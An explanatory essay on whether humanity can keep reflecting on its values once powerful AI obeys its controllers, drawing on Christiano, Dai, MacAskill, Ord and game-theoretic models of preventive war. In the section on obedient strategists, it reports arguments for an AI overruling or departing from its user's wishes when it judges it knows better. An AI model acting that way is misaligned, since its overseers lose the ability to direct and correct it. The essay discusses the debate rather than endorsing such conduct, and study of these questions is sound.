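# Can humanity keep deliberating about its values once powerful AI obeys its controllers?

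## What is meant by waiting until reflection is done?

People disagree deeply about ethics, and judging by past moral opinion, the present generation has little reason to think it has finally got things right. Anyone planning for very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) still has to decide what such systems should aim at. One common answer is to build AI that does what the people in charge of it want, keep those people in charge, and decide what to value later, with more time and better tools for thinking. We can call this a *holding pattern*, an open-ended period in which those with power avoid irreversible choices while people work out what to value.

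The period of reflection might not last. Rivalry between the people who control the AI, fear of attack, impatience, or a slow change in what they care about could lead them to act on their current values and make the result permanent. This problem is mostly about people and institutions, and it arises even if engineers fully succeed in making AI obedient.

### Obedient AI

An AI system is *intent-aligned* if it is trying to do what its operator wants. Paul Christiano, who once ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, gave roughly this definition in 2021 to Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research. The definition covers only motive, so an intent-aligned system can still misread an instruction or miss a side effect. It can also work towards something dreadful if that is what its operator wants. *Obedient* is a convenient but slightly rough shorthand, because a system that is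 really trying to do what someone wants will sometimes stop and ask before carrying out an ambiguous order. The *controller*, often called the "principal" in the literature, is the person, company or government whose instructions the system follows.

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill distinguished three problems that are often called "alignment" in *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, a 2018 Future of Life Institute podcast interview. The first is getting a system to do what its user wants, such as tidying a room without putting the cat in the bin. The second is working out what a society wants when its members want different things. The third, which he called the actual alignment problem, is finding out what is right. Solving the first two does not solve the third. MacAskill pointed out that a few hundred years ago, asking what "society" wants would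 have meant asking what white men want.

### The long reflection

MacAskill's advice on the actual alignment problem was to "punt it". He thought humanity should first reduce the risk of extinction to almost zero, then build a society that keeps as many options open as it can and gradually improves its moral understanding. He called this period the *long reflection*. AI systems could help by doing moral philosophy and offering arguments, but humans would keep the final judgement about right and wrong, or hand it over only slowly.

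Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, described the same order of steps when Fitch interviewed him about his book *The Precipice*. Humanity first achieves "existential security", which means lasting protection against catastrophes that would destroy its potential. Then comes the Long Reflection, which Ord pictures as a public conversation that people could join, or ignore while they got on with other projects. Participants might discuss how far humans should alter their own bodies, how to govern other planets, and whether humanity should have one unified future or many different ones.

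The *Long reflection* page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists published suggestions for how long the reflection would take. Ord says centuries or more, Greaves and colleagues say perhaps tens of thousands of years, the writer Wei Dai says thousands or millions, and MacAskill says perhaps a million. These figures are more about how much time humanity could spend than predictions of how much it will need. MacAskill reasons that the Earth has half a billion to a billion years left, so even a million years of thought would use at most 0.2% of that time. More recent estimates can be far shorter. Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, mentions unpublished discussions in which people seriously consider a reflection of only weeks, because large numbers of very fast AI systems might do most of the thinking. The range matters a great deal here because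 a truce that holds for a month might not last for a thousand years.

Critics doubt that security and reflection come apart so neatly. Removing nearly all existential risk would probably take large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space settlement and cognitive enhancement, and EA Forum contributors note that these are the very decisions people were supposed to reflect on first. That seems right. It suggests that a holding pattern can only be a matter of degree, with some big choices made early so that others can stay open. (MacAskill now has a somewhat different halfway house in view, *viatopia*, a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.)

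One attraction of postponement, which few ethical proposals share, is that people can support it without agreeing on what ethics is. Moral realists think there are moral truths that people can get right or wrong, and anti-realists deny this. Christiano told Filan that a realist will want to know whether humanity's deliberation converges on the truth, while someone who sees no fact of the matter can still ask, "Are we happy with the people we become?" Both have reason to be careful, because there are few second tries. A society that has gone down a bad path will by then be content with where it is, and there is nobody outside it to call for another attempt.

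Moral realism doesn't give anyone a reason to hurry either. MacAskill is sympathetic to realism, but thought it would be reckless to tell a very capable AI to figure out what is right and then do it, since that would close off every other option. He also expects small moral differences to have larger consequences as power grows. A utilitarian who wants to satisfy preferences and one who wants to maximise good experiences recommend much the same things today, but with few technological limits they might fill the universe quite differently.

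The agreement doesn't include everyone, though. Someone who thinks ethics is only a matter of what they want now, and doesn't care what they would want after more thought, gains nothing from waiting. Someone certain of a religion or an ideology may also see no benefit in it. MacAskill worried that the first view, a simple subjectivism, is so common, at least among educated Westerners, that the question of what humanity ought to do might never come up. When asked whether events would follow his plan, he thought it "very unlikely".

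### Lock-in

Waiting matters only if some choices are hard to take back. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, define *lock-in* by comparing the outlook before and after a given moment. An important feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at that moment if two conditions hold:

- Before it, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
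- After it, the uncertainty is much smaller, and far fewer possibilities keep a non-trivial probability.

The probabilities are those an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours. Human extinction meets both conditions. So would a wave of independent expeditions to the stars, if it made global coordination permanently impossible. The authors worry especially about *global value lock-in*. Before such an event, powerful actors might end up with any of a wide range of values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

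Under the simpler test in Ord's book, lock-in has happened once key aspects of the future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this test because it requires specifying who finds them impossible to change. The guardians of a fixed order, for example, might have the power to alter it but, by design, never want to. Finnveden et al. admit that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix somebody's current best guess from the settled view of a society that has thought for ages and remains open to argument. Reflection that reaches a firm conclusion therefore also ends in lock-in, so the danger in the case of waiting is that lock-in happens too early.

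Their paper is mostly about whether AI could preserve and enforce a chosen set of values for millions of years. They think it could, but they say much less about how likely anyone is to use it that way. Waiting until reflection is done would require some of the same capabilities. They suggest it could be good to have institutions that change only through a few endorsed processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

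### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and a long-standing contributor to these debates, has pressed the worry that obedient AI is not enough. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, starts from the claim that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. Assuming that everything else about AI goes well, he knew of five ways this might happen:

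1. People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
2. People solve *metaphilosophy*, which means understanding philosophical reasoning as well as they now understand mathematical reasoning. They program that into the AI, and it solves the problems on its own.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or runs simulations of humans who do the reasoning.
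4. Everyone coordinates to stop technological progress after AI but before space colonisation, and humanity holds a long reflection.
5. AI systems obey their users. Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AI keeps them safe and gets them a fair share of the universe until they have the answers. There are enough such users for the future to be mostly good, and ignorance causes no disaster in the meantime.

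The fifth route is to keep humans in control. A holding pattern also draws on the fourth route, because it requires powerful people to jointly refrain from certain steps.

Dai expects something to go wrong on every route. He thinks the philosophy will fairly likely take humanity at least a hundred years, which leaves little hope of finishing before powerful AI arrives. Metaphilosophy is no easier to finish in time, since it is itself a philosophical problem, and an AI built by people who have made little progress on it probably won't help much. He thinks training machines to imitate human philosophers is riskier than leaving the work to humans, and he had seen no better method. Developers may also neglect philosophical ability because customers pay for technical ability. A worldwide halt for reflection would face competitive pressure and be hard to coordinate.

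His objections to the obedience route matter most here. Even users who care about philosophy could have their values corrupted, either deliberately by someone else's AI or accidentally by their own. If companies compete to please their customers, every customer has to be careful, including those who want risky things. If the AI instead answers to a few overseers, they hold tremendous power, which is itself corrupting. In a fast-moving world, the AI would also have to keep asking its overseers about unfamiliar matters. Those questions might warp their judgement, and wanting to be cautious doesn't help much if nobody knows what caution requires.

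Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that he was most optimistic about the fifth route and thought it might "just work". He argued that overseers who care about philosophy will have thought about their values drifting, and can tell an obedient AI to guard against this and to work on metaphilosophy. Shah saw deliberate corruption of values as an incentive problem for policy to address, and he hoped that overseers, rather than end users, would hold most of the power. When Dai objected that such power corrupts, Shah agreed that this was a problem.

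Another commenter called the list an argument from lack of imagination. Dai answered that it was only the list he and others had been able to come up with, and that repeated failure to find an easy route is some evidence that there isn't one. Someone else asked whether a pretty good future, as opposed to the best possible one, needs so much philosophy. Dai conceded "a significant chance that we could just get lucky", but did not want to rely on it.

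Neither side settled the matter, and Dai said his own arguments were not watertight. But the exchange made clear that Shah's optimism depends on overseers who are careful, know about value drift and hold most of the power. Making AI more obedient does not produce such overseers. Shah remarked that the fifth route "seems like a question about humans rather than about AI". Dai disagreed because the route also needs a way to stop AI from corrupting people's values, which he thought was at least as much about AIs as about humans.

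### The instability argument

Dai's worry covers every way of ending up with the wrong philosophy. A narrower argument grants that obedient AI works, and even that people would reach good answers given enough time, and concludes that they probably won't get the time. It has four premises:

1. Obedient AI leaves the choice of ends to its controllers.
2. Waiting costs at least some controllers something. They may lose ground to a rival, put off things they want, or risk a verdict that goes against their present values.
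3. Where there are several controllers, one capable defector can end the waiting for everyone.
4. A controller who acts early can make the result permanent.

If all four premises are true, the holding pattern will tend to end before the reflection does, locking in the values of whoever moved first. The first premise follows from the definition of intent alignment, but the other three are claims about the world and could be false. The second would weaken, for instance, under an arrangement the literature calls *decoupling*, in which the results of deliberation do not depend on who is winning the competition for power.

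The third premise gives the argument much of its force, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose five controllers share the world's powerful AI, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of breaking ranks in any year. Nobody has measured this risk, and 0.5% is deliberately low. The chance that none of them breaks ranks for 100 years is 0.995 to the power 500 (five controllers times 100 years), or about 8%. The chance is already down to 50% after roughly 28 years.

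The longer a reflection lasts, the less likely it is to finish undisturbed. On the same numbers, a reflection of one year would have about a 98% chance, and one of ten years a 78% chance. For a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years, each controller's yearly chance of breaking ranks would have to be about two in a million. *AGI and Lock-in* makes the more general point that a society with a fixed yearly probability of entering some stable state should expect to end up in one eventually. This conclusion depends on the probability not falling too fast. If each controller's 0.5% halved every decade, perhaps because the five learned to check on one another, there would be a roughly 70% chance that none of them ever broke ranks.

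Two further assumptions behind the 8% need to be checked against evidence of how rivals actually behave. The first is that the controllers act independently. If the same crises drove all five, so that they broke ranks only in the same years, the chance of lasting a century would be 61%, the same as for a single controller. Dependence can also lower the chance, because a controller who suspects that another is about to break ranks has a reason to do so first. One controller's wavering then raises the 0.5% annual risk for all of them.

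The other assumption is that one defector is enough to end the waiting. If the remaining four controllers could always stop a lone defector and restore the truce, the waiting would end only if two or more defected in the same year. The chance of lasting the century would then be about 98%. Whether four controllers could do that depends on how much of a head start the defector gets.

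## How could obedient AI let people wait without losing power?

People who are undecided about ethics could keep earning, building and defending themselves while they think, and obedient AI might do nearly all of that work for them. If so, they would lose little power by waiting, and a defector's head start would matter less than if they had done nothing in the meantime. This would make the second premise of the instability argument much weaker.

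### Why a pause is hard

Christiano separates deliberation from competition. *Deliberation* is thinking about what we want, learning about the world, talking to each other and resolving disagreements. *Competition* is making money, running political campaigns, buying advertising and fighting wars. He worries that competition changes the people who take part in it. It rewards communities for being able to win a fight, for delegating to whichever AI is available first, and for adopting the ideas that spread best, whether or not anyone would endorse them on reflection. He expects competition to get faster and more complicated over the next hundred years, as AI systems replace people in it.

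The obvious remedy is to stop competing for a while. In Christiano's example, Alice and Bob agree to stop fighting until they have worked out what they want. A ceasefire alone isn't enough, because Bob's economy may grow faster during the truce and leave him able to dictate terms. The agreement therefore has to cover any economic development that could give one of them an advantage later, and Alice would have to monitor Bob's factories and laboratories as well as his army.

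Pausing the development of AI or weapons also changes how valuable everyone's existing strengths are, so those who stand to lose will resist it. Christiano doesn't dismiss an ambitious pause, but he thinks it is uncertain and distant enough that people probably need a stopgap.

### Competing by proxy

His stopgap is decoupling, in which Alice and Bob keep competing but try not to let the competition affect what they conclude. A pause is the special case in which they finish deliberating before they start competing. People can already decouple to a limited extent. Someone might spend thirty years building a fortune and plan to decide at sixty what to use it for, but thirty years of business will have changed the person who decides.

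Obedient AI could remove much of that trouble. The arrangement would go roughly like this:

1. Alice tells her AI to make money, protect her and keep her in control of what it acquires. She doesn't tell it what the money is ultimately for, because she doesn't know yet.
2. Bob does the same, and the two AI systems compete on their owners' behalf.
3. As the systems improve, Alice and Bob add less and less to the competition. Eventually they can leave it altogether and lose almost nothing.
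4. They deliberate at whatever pace suits them.
5. Once they know what they want, they direct their AI systems to use the accumulated influence accordingly.

Christiano's condition is that the AI systems must be competent enough to keep their owners safe and isolate them from the fallout of the competition. This is hard to meet. Alice has to survive whatever Bob's side does, including bombs, new diseases and attacks on her food supply. Her AI must still follow her instructions at the end, perhaps after many generations of upgrades. She also has to stay in touch with other people, because she can hardly deliberate well alone. That contact exposes her to manipulation, a risk that Christiano does not think decoupling can fully remove.

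He imagines many people continuing to live recognisably human lives behind this protection while their machines do incomprehensible things elsewhere. He thinks explosive economic growth and something close to technological maturity are likely within 50 to 100 years, and perhaps much sooner, but he doesn't think people should change nearly that fast. The kind of moral change we know and trust comes from people talking, adjusting their norms and raising children who adjust them again.

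Christiano also worries that decoupling could work too well. Today, a person who never thinks about what their resources are for, or a community whose bad reasoning leads it to insane conclusions, would tend to lose influence to others who care more or see more clearly. Perfect decoupling would preserve their influence however badly they thought. Christiano is still comfortable with the idea overall, but he would like to keep some competitive pressure, for instance by letting states compete to be good places to live.

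### The strategy-stealing assumption

None of this helps if Alice's AI falls steadily behind a rival that isn't waiting. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) states the condition she needs to keep up: for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans must have an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of *flexible influence*. Flexible influence is power and resources that can later serve whatever goals their owner settles on. Christiano had unaligned AI in mind as the rival, but the assumption applies equally to a rival controller who has obedient AI and has already decided what to do with the universe.

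The intuition is that very different goals call for much the same first steps. A rival who wants to cover the galaxy in monuments first needs energy, factories and security. Alice's AI can acquire these too, while leaving open whether to build monuments. The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about board games in which both players have the same moves available and an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the second player's winning strategy herself. Nobody takes anything from anyone, and Dai complained that the word "stealing" misleads people.

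Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, supplied the mathematics in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. Each of *n* players chooses an action and receives a nonnegative share of a total, with the shares adding up to 1. The game is symmetric, so swapping two players' actions swaps their shares and changes nothing else. She proves that if a coalition contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number greater than 1, and knows the policies of everyone outside it, then it has a policy that wins at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total in expectation.

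If *k* is 100 in the proof, people who want to deliberate make up 99% of the players and a single rival bloc makes up 1%. The deliberators divide themselves into 99 groups, each as large as the rival bloc. Every group independently picks its actions from the same probability distribution that the rival uses. The 100 groups then differ only in name, so each can expect a 1% share, and the deliberators together can expect 99%. They don't need to know which resources will turn out to be valuable, because copying the rival gives them the benefit of whatever the rival knows.

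This is encouraging for a large majority but much less so for anyone else. Taylor also proves that a minority can be guaranteed almost nothing. In her example, the players who choose the most popular action split everything. A majority can agree on a random action, which outsiders will rarely guess. So if five controllers each hold a fifth of the world's powerful AI, the theorem doesn't guarantee any one of them a fifth of the total if the other four combine. A bare majority isn't guaranteed a proportional share either. A commenter pointed out that in some games a coalition of just under two thirds of the players can get no more than half the total.

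Copying a strategy is also harder in practice than in the theorem. The right actions depend on where you are and what you own, so the coalition has to adapt the rival's plan to its own circumstances, and Taylor did not know how to describe that step. The coalition also has to find out what the plan is, although a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

The shares in Taylor's game always add up to 1, so nobody can destroy anything. Real rivals can destroy things, which gives them ways to threaten or attack that the theorem doesn't cover. Her result is also only about expected shares. In a winner-take-all contest, a 99% expected share means a 99% chance of everything and a 1% chance of nothing. Five equally matched controllers in such a contest would each have a one-in-five chance of winning, which does little to protect anyone's right to keep thinking.

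Dai suggested treating strategy-stealing as a goal to work towards, since so much has to go right before it holds. That makes sense only if the goal is feasible and if keeping a fair share of flexible influence would get people most of what they want. If either condition fails, he thought, it would be better to seek a lead large enough to stop unaligned AI from arising, or to get the world's governments to coordinate on preventing it. Christiano agreed that the research goal would benefit from its own name.

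### What can go wrong when the AI is obedient

Christiano's essay lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Some are failures to make AI obedient, but others would remain even if every AI did exactly what its controller wanted.

An AI that acts conservatively and stops to consult people will be slower than one that does neither. People also need air, food and freedom from plague. A rival who doesn't care whether humans survive can threaten all of these, and humans can't make an equivalent threat in return. Taylor's 99 groups are each as well coordinated as the rival, but real groups of people quarrel and have laws and taboos that a single-minded opponent can ignore.

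Impatience is a different problem. Many people care more about the next few decades than about the distant future, and will spend their resources accordingly. Christiano thought they might lose influence this way only once. They would have less influence in the long run, in proportion to how little they cared about it, but the basic dynamics would stay the same. Dai called this "too glib". If people would conclude on reflection that they should have cared far more about the long run, even a single loss of influence could mean losing much of the value the universe might have had. Christiano said he shared the concern, and added that people may also hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

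I think the assumption is false if taken literally, as a reader might conclude from a list this long. Nobody should expect 99% of the resources to yield exactly 99% of the future. But a waiting period only requires the shortfall to stay small for long enough.

### How large a handicap can deliberators afford?

Suppose the deliberators start with 99% of the world's resources, and their caution holds their growth to 9% a year. A rival with fixed goals starts with the other 1% and grows at 10%. After *t* years the deliberators' share is

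99 × 1.09^*t* / (99 × 1.09^*t* + 1.10^*t*).

They still have about 97.5% after a century, about half after 500 years, and about 1% after 1,000 years. The table shows what happens with larger and smaller handicaps. All the growth rates are invented for illustration.

| Deliberators' growth (rival grows 10%) | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
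| 9.9% | 99.0% | 98.9% | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| 9% | 98.9% | 97.5% | 51% | 1% |
| 5% | 98.4% | 49% | almost nothing | almost nothing |

The power that deliberators lose by waiting depends roughly on their handicap multiplied by the length of the wait. A handicap of one percentage point for a century does about as much damage as a tenth of a point for a thousand years. Even a severe handicap has little effect over ten years, so deliberators would lose little power during a reflection that fast AI systems could finish in weeks. If the reflection lasted many centuries, they would need to be almost exactly as fast as their fastest rival.

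The outcome also depends on the starting share, and 99% is a generous assumption. Suppose one of the five equal controllers stops deliberating and grows at 10% a year, while the other four keep deliberating and grow at 9%. The four's combined share of the total falls from 80% to 62% after a century, and the defector overtakes all four combined after about 150 years.

The calculation is probably too pessimistic in assuming that the handicap is always the same fraction of what the deliberators own. Some costs of waiting are closer to fixed. Feeding and protecting a population of roughly constant size costs about the same each year, even as the deliberators' resources grow. Suppose they could grow at 10% like their rival, but have to pay a fixed annual bill equal to 1% of their *initial* resources. In the first year they grow at 9%, exactly as before. But the bill soon becomes a negligible fraction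 of their resources, and their share settles at about 98.9%, however long they wait. That is a one-time loss of the kind Christiano had in mind. The effect of waiting therefore depends heavily on whether being careful costs a fixed amount or a fixed percentage.

Growth at these rates also can't continue forever. Over 500 years, the combined resources in the example would increase about ten billion billion times. If energy use grew in step with resources, it would reach the Sun's entire output after about 350 years, when the deliberators would still hold about 80% of resources. The speed of light would then limit expansion to other stars, making steady percentage growth impossible. So the wait in the table should count only the years when rivals can still overtake each other by growing. Deliberation could safely last much longer than that, provided nobody could take what others already had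 by force.

Some handicaps may come from the values themselves. In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for ways in which good values might be at an inherent disadvantage against other values. Wanting happy descendants isn't obviously a disadvantage, because people who want them can expand at full speed first and improve lives later. Refusing to use certain means of growth is harder to make up for. If the fastest growth required making vast numbers of conscious machines miserable, deliberators who refused to do so would fall behind by some percentage every year. They would also have to decide quite early whether machines can be miserable, which is one of the questions they had hoped to put off.

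### Can an obedient AI be a good strategist?

Dai argued in the comments under Christiano's essay that the handicap might come from obedience itself. People often make mistakes compared with what an ideal strategist would do to achieve their deepest goals. An AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that understands the goals and pursues them directly, especially if unaligned systems can exploit the mistakes. For example, a controller might refuse to buy a mine because she can't see why the ore will matter in twenty years. Her AI would then lose the mine to a rival unless it overruled her, in which case it would no longer be obedient in any ordinary sense. Dai added that humans may be unable to copy a subtle strategy because they cannot understand it. He saw a fundamental tension between serving people's short-term preferences and succeeding in the long run.

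Christiano replied that he hadn't meant preferences as narrow as "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable." A better instruction would be to make money and keep the user in control of the company and its profits. An even better one would be to acquire flexible influence that the user can apply to whatever she wants, which would let the AI buy the mine.

Dai wasn't satisfied, because Christiano's earlier writing had described systems with much simpler tasks, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. Dai suspected that "short-term preferences" had a narrow meaning when the topic was safety and a broad one when it was competitiveness. Christiano answered that the simpler systems were only a step in training. He said the deployed AI would learn from an even smarter one, and its assessment of which resources were worth having would reflect all the knowledge available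 to unaligned systems. By "preferences" he meant what the user would want on reflection, including her preference to stay in control and be well informed.

That answer makes the AI more competitive, but it requires more trust. Another commenter, riceissa, observed that a person's reflective self and present self will disagree about many things, so an AI that follows the reflective self may well upset the present one. Christiano thought that if a well-calibrated AI that understood humans well decided to depart from what its user considered proper deference, we should expect it to be right on average.

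This is a serious problem for people who are waiting, because they postponed the big questions until they knew what they would want on reflection. An AI that acts on its prediction of their answers partly settles those questions early. I think this is tolerable where the AI's judgement concerns means, such as mines and power stations, but much less so where a strategic decision, such as a choice of allies, might also affect what people come to value. If the AI brings every such decision back to its controller, safety improves but growth slows. Neither Dai nor Christiano quantifies that trade-off, and the table shows how much depends on its size.

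### Could AI do the philosophy faster?

AI might shorten the wait by helping people think, which would make the handicap matter less. Dai discussed this in 2025 with Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who now works on AI alignment, in the comments on Ord's *How well does RL scale?* (2025). That essay argues that scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding successful behaviour, brings surprisingly poor returns in language models. Dai had wondered why a philosopher like Ord was studying training methods when so many philosophical problems in AI safety had nobody working on them.

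Thornley agreed that the problems were important but thought they were nearly intractable for now. A serious attempt at any one of them would probably take a book and probably still fail to persuade other philosophers. Derek Parfit spent decades trying to settle the central questions of ethics in *On What Matters*, and very few of his colleagues came to agree with him. Proofs in population ethics and decision theory show that every possible answer has some unwelcome implication.

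Thornley was more hopeful about waiting for better tools. If alignment succeeds, he expects it to produce an assistant with no philosophical views of its own that it wants to act on. People could ask it a question and get back every available position, the serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Human philosophers spend whole careers working out a small part of this, and they make errors, so their successors can't rely even on that part. An assistant that did all of it quickly and accurately would be "a huge boost to philosophical progress", and people would still decide what to believe.

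Dai replied that the map could be very large, because arguments branch and nobody knows how many layers of reply and counter-reply a problem needs before someone can solve it. Suppose every claim attracts three responses. After ten layers there are almost 90,000 claims, which would take one person nearly four working years to read at five minutes each. Fifteen layers would take about 900 years. Somebody therefore has to choose which branches to follow, and AI systems may lack the philosophical judgement to do it. Dai also noted that philosophers who have read the same literature still draw different conclusions from it. He expected many people to be "very tempted" to let AI systems draw the conclusions for them, especially if AI were speeding up technology and so creating urgent philosophical problems about how to use it.

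Thornley remarked that checking a philosophical argument takes nearly as long as producing one. He was explaining why progress had been slow, but his point also counts against the idea that people could keep final judgement over arguments that machines produce by the million. People could divide the reading among themselves, or use some AI systems to check others. Either way, most people would accept conclusions on trust. Most people already accept results in physics this way, but physicists can point to experiments that worked.

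Decoupling might relieve some of the pressure that worries Dai. If Alice's AI keeps her safe and prosperous while she thinks, she has no deadline and can take her time, or argue about her values with her neighbours for a generation. But her AI will face philosophical questions while it competes. It may have to decide whether the minds in a rival's data centre have interests that she would care about, or whether to accept a bargain that closes off part of the future in return for peace. The competition determines when these questions need answers, so Alice can either answer in a hurry or let the AI answer for her.

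## Why might a controller of obedient AI strike first?

Keeping pace with a rival protects Alice only if the rival can't take what she has by force. A fanatic might well order an obedient AI to take it. But someone who would have been happy to keep deliberating in peace might also give that order out of fear, and this is the harder case for anyone who hopes the deliberation will last.

For decades, political scientists have studied why states strike first. States have nobody above them who can enforce their agreements, and the controllers of very powerful AI might be in the same position. Political scientists distinguish two reasons for striking first. A *preemptive* attacker strikes because the other side seems about to strike. A *preventive* attacker strikes because its own relative power is about to fall, even if the other side has no plan to attack. Bob might calm Alice's preemptive fear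 by visibly standing his forces down, but that does little for a preventive fear, which is about how strong he will be in five years.

### How one side's safety threatens another

Robert Jervis described the basic difficulty in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a *security dilemma*, the steps one side takes to be safe make the other side less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but Britain before the First World War needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy could also threaten Germany's trade and colonies. British ministers complained that a stronger German fleet would expose Britain to invasion, but they often overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

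The security dilemma is mild if states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and if defending is easier than attacking, because peaceful states can then all be secure at once. Decoupling seems to make the first condition hard to meet. Alice's AI is gathering flexible influence, and Bob can't confirm that her power stations are for defence by inspecting them, because Alice herself hasn't decided what they are for.

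Jervis also pointed out that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors to a peaceful policy, since people change their minds and new leaders come to power. A controller in the middle of a long reflection is an extreme case, because the reflection is meant to change her mind.

How much this matters depends on how much damage a betrayal would do. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until a troublemaker had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on several sides, and waiting that long would have put it in grave danger, so it claimed a right to intervene early in other countries' affairs. Like Britain, a controller who could survive a surprise attack has time to find out whether a rival is really defecting.

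### Why don't they make a deal?

Fear alone doesn't explain an attack, because two sides that can foresee the likely outcome of a war could agree to a division that reflects it and avoid the destruction. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that any explanation of war between rational leaders has to show what stops them from reaching such an agreement.

Suppose Alice and Bob are disputing something that yields 1 unit of value a year, and each values a benefit next year at 90% of the same benefit now. The whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. The winner of a war gets the entire stream, but each side loses 1 unit by fighting. If they are evenly matched, fighting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to each of them. Both are therefore better off with any division that gives each more than 4, such as an even split, which gives each 5.

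Fearon found two main reasons why they might still fight. One is *private information*. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has a motive to mislead. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan would have gained by correcting Russia's overconfidence. But the Russians had no reason to believe mere announcements, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

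The other reason is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides prefer a deal to war, but the deal fails because one of them cannot bind itself to keep it later. This can happen even if both sides have complete information, including that neither is greedy. It is the more serious threat to a holding pattern because better intelligence and franker talks won't remove it.

### Striking before the other side does

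Fearon illustrates the preemptive case with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings, which often make people behave, don't help here because a man who has been shot can't punish the shooter later.

Whether peace can hold depends on how large the advantage of striking first is. Suppose two sides are dividing a prize worth 10, and war costs each of them 1. If whoever strikes first wins 80% of the time, striking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 to either side. Each would need at least 7 to leave the other alone, but there are only 10 to share. If the first striker wins only 55% of the time, striking is worth 4.5, and an even split will hold. No division can hold once the gap between the first striker's chance of winning and the other side's exceeds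 the combined costs of war as a share of the prize. Here those costs are 20% of the prize, and an 80% chance of winning gives a gap of 60 percentage points. Even then, both sides would do better with an even split than by fighting, since they can't both go first, but neither can rely on the other to stick to it.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that this is a problem of shifting power. If Alice keeps talking today, she gives Bob the chance to strike first. That shifts the balance of power in his favour, even though neither of them has acquired new weapons.

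Fearon himself doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, but he found no sign that this made them think war was inevitable. They had also lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thought it more likely that such advantages leave fewer workable deals and so make other disputes more dangerous.

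*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), by the economist Thomas Schelling, examines a "multiplier" effect in which small initial chances of an attack grow because each side fears what the other fears. Schelling asked whether this could happen to two rational players who understood their situation.

An invented example with the same 55% advantage shows how this might happen. Peace is worth 5 to Alice, striking first is worth 4.5, and being struck first is worth 0.45 × 10 − 1 = 3.5. She should therefore strike only if she thinks the chance that Bob will attack is above one third. She thinks there is a 10% chance that he is plainly hostile, which isn't enough. But she also thinks there is a 25% chance that he is nervous and would strike if he saw even a 10% risk of being attacked. Bob sees a 10% chance that Alice is hostile, so if he is nervous, he will strike. This raises the total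 risk to 35%, so Alice strikes. A calm Bob who can follow her reasoning will try to strike before she does.

Fearon was sceptical of this sort of spiral. He thought that if each side wants to attack only when the other is about to, they should be able to resolve the problem by talking, and he cited an earlier argument by Powell that no such dynamic exists between rational adversaries. That seems right when neither side has any real doubt about the other. But the example starts with a 10% chance of plain hostility, and talking won't remove it, because a hostile Bob would also claim to be peaceful. Mutual fear probably makes existing suspicion much worse, but is unlikely to start without it.

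### Striking before one's power falls

Preventive motives seem to have mattered more in history. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

Suppose Alice is ahead and Bob is catching up. She would win a war with probability 0.7 this year, but only 0.3 from next year onwards. Striking now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to her.

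If she waits, the most Bob can give her this year is the whole year's benefit, which is 1. From next year he is the stronger side and doesn't have to offer her more than she could get by fighting, which is 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. Waiting is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 today, less than half of what she gets by striking. If Bob later offers only what she could get by fighting, waiting beats striking only if her chance of winning stays above about 66%, so even a fall from 70% to 65% would make her attack.

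This assumes that Bob takes full advantage of his new position. Powell's version allows for the most generous terms Bob would have reason to honour. Once he is stronger, war would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to him, so he won't accept less than 6, which leaves at most 4 for Alice. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 to her, still less than the 6 she gets from striking now. But on these terms, waiting would be better if her later chance of winning a war stayed above about 0.46, a much easier condition to meet.

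A promise that Bob couldn't break would change the answer. If it bound him to a permanent split of 70% for Alice and 30% for himself, she would get 7 and he would get 3.

| What Alice does | What she can expect | Worth to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes now | A 70% chance of everything, less the cost of war | 6 |
| Waits, and Bob later concedes the minimum | 1 this year, then terms worth 2 | 2.8 |
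| Waits, and Bob later concedes as much as he credibly could | 1 this year, then terms worth 4 | 4.6 |
| Waits, with Bob bound to a 70/30 split | 0.7 every year | 7 |

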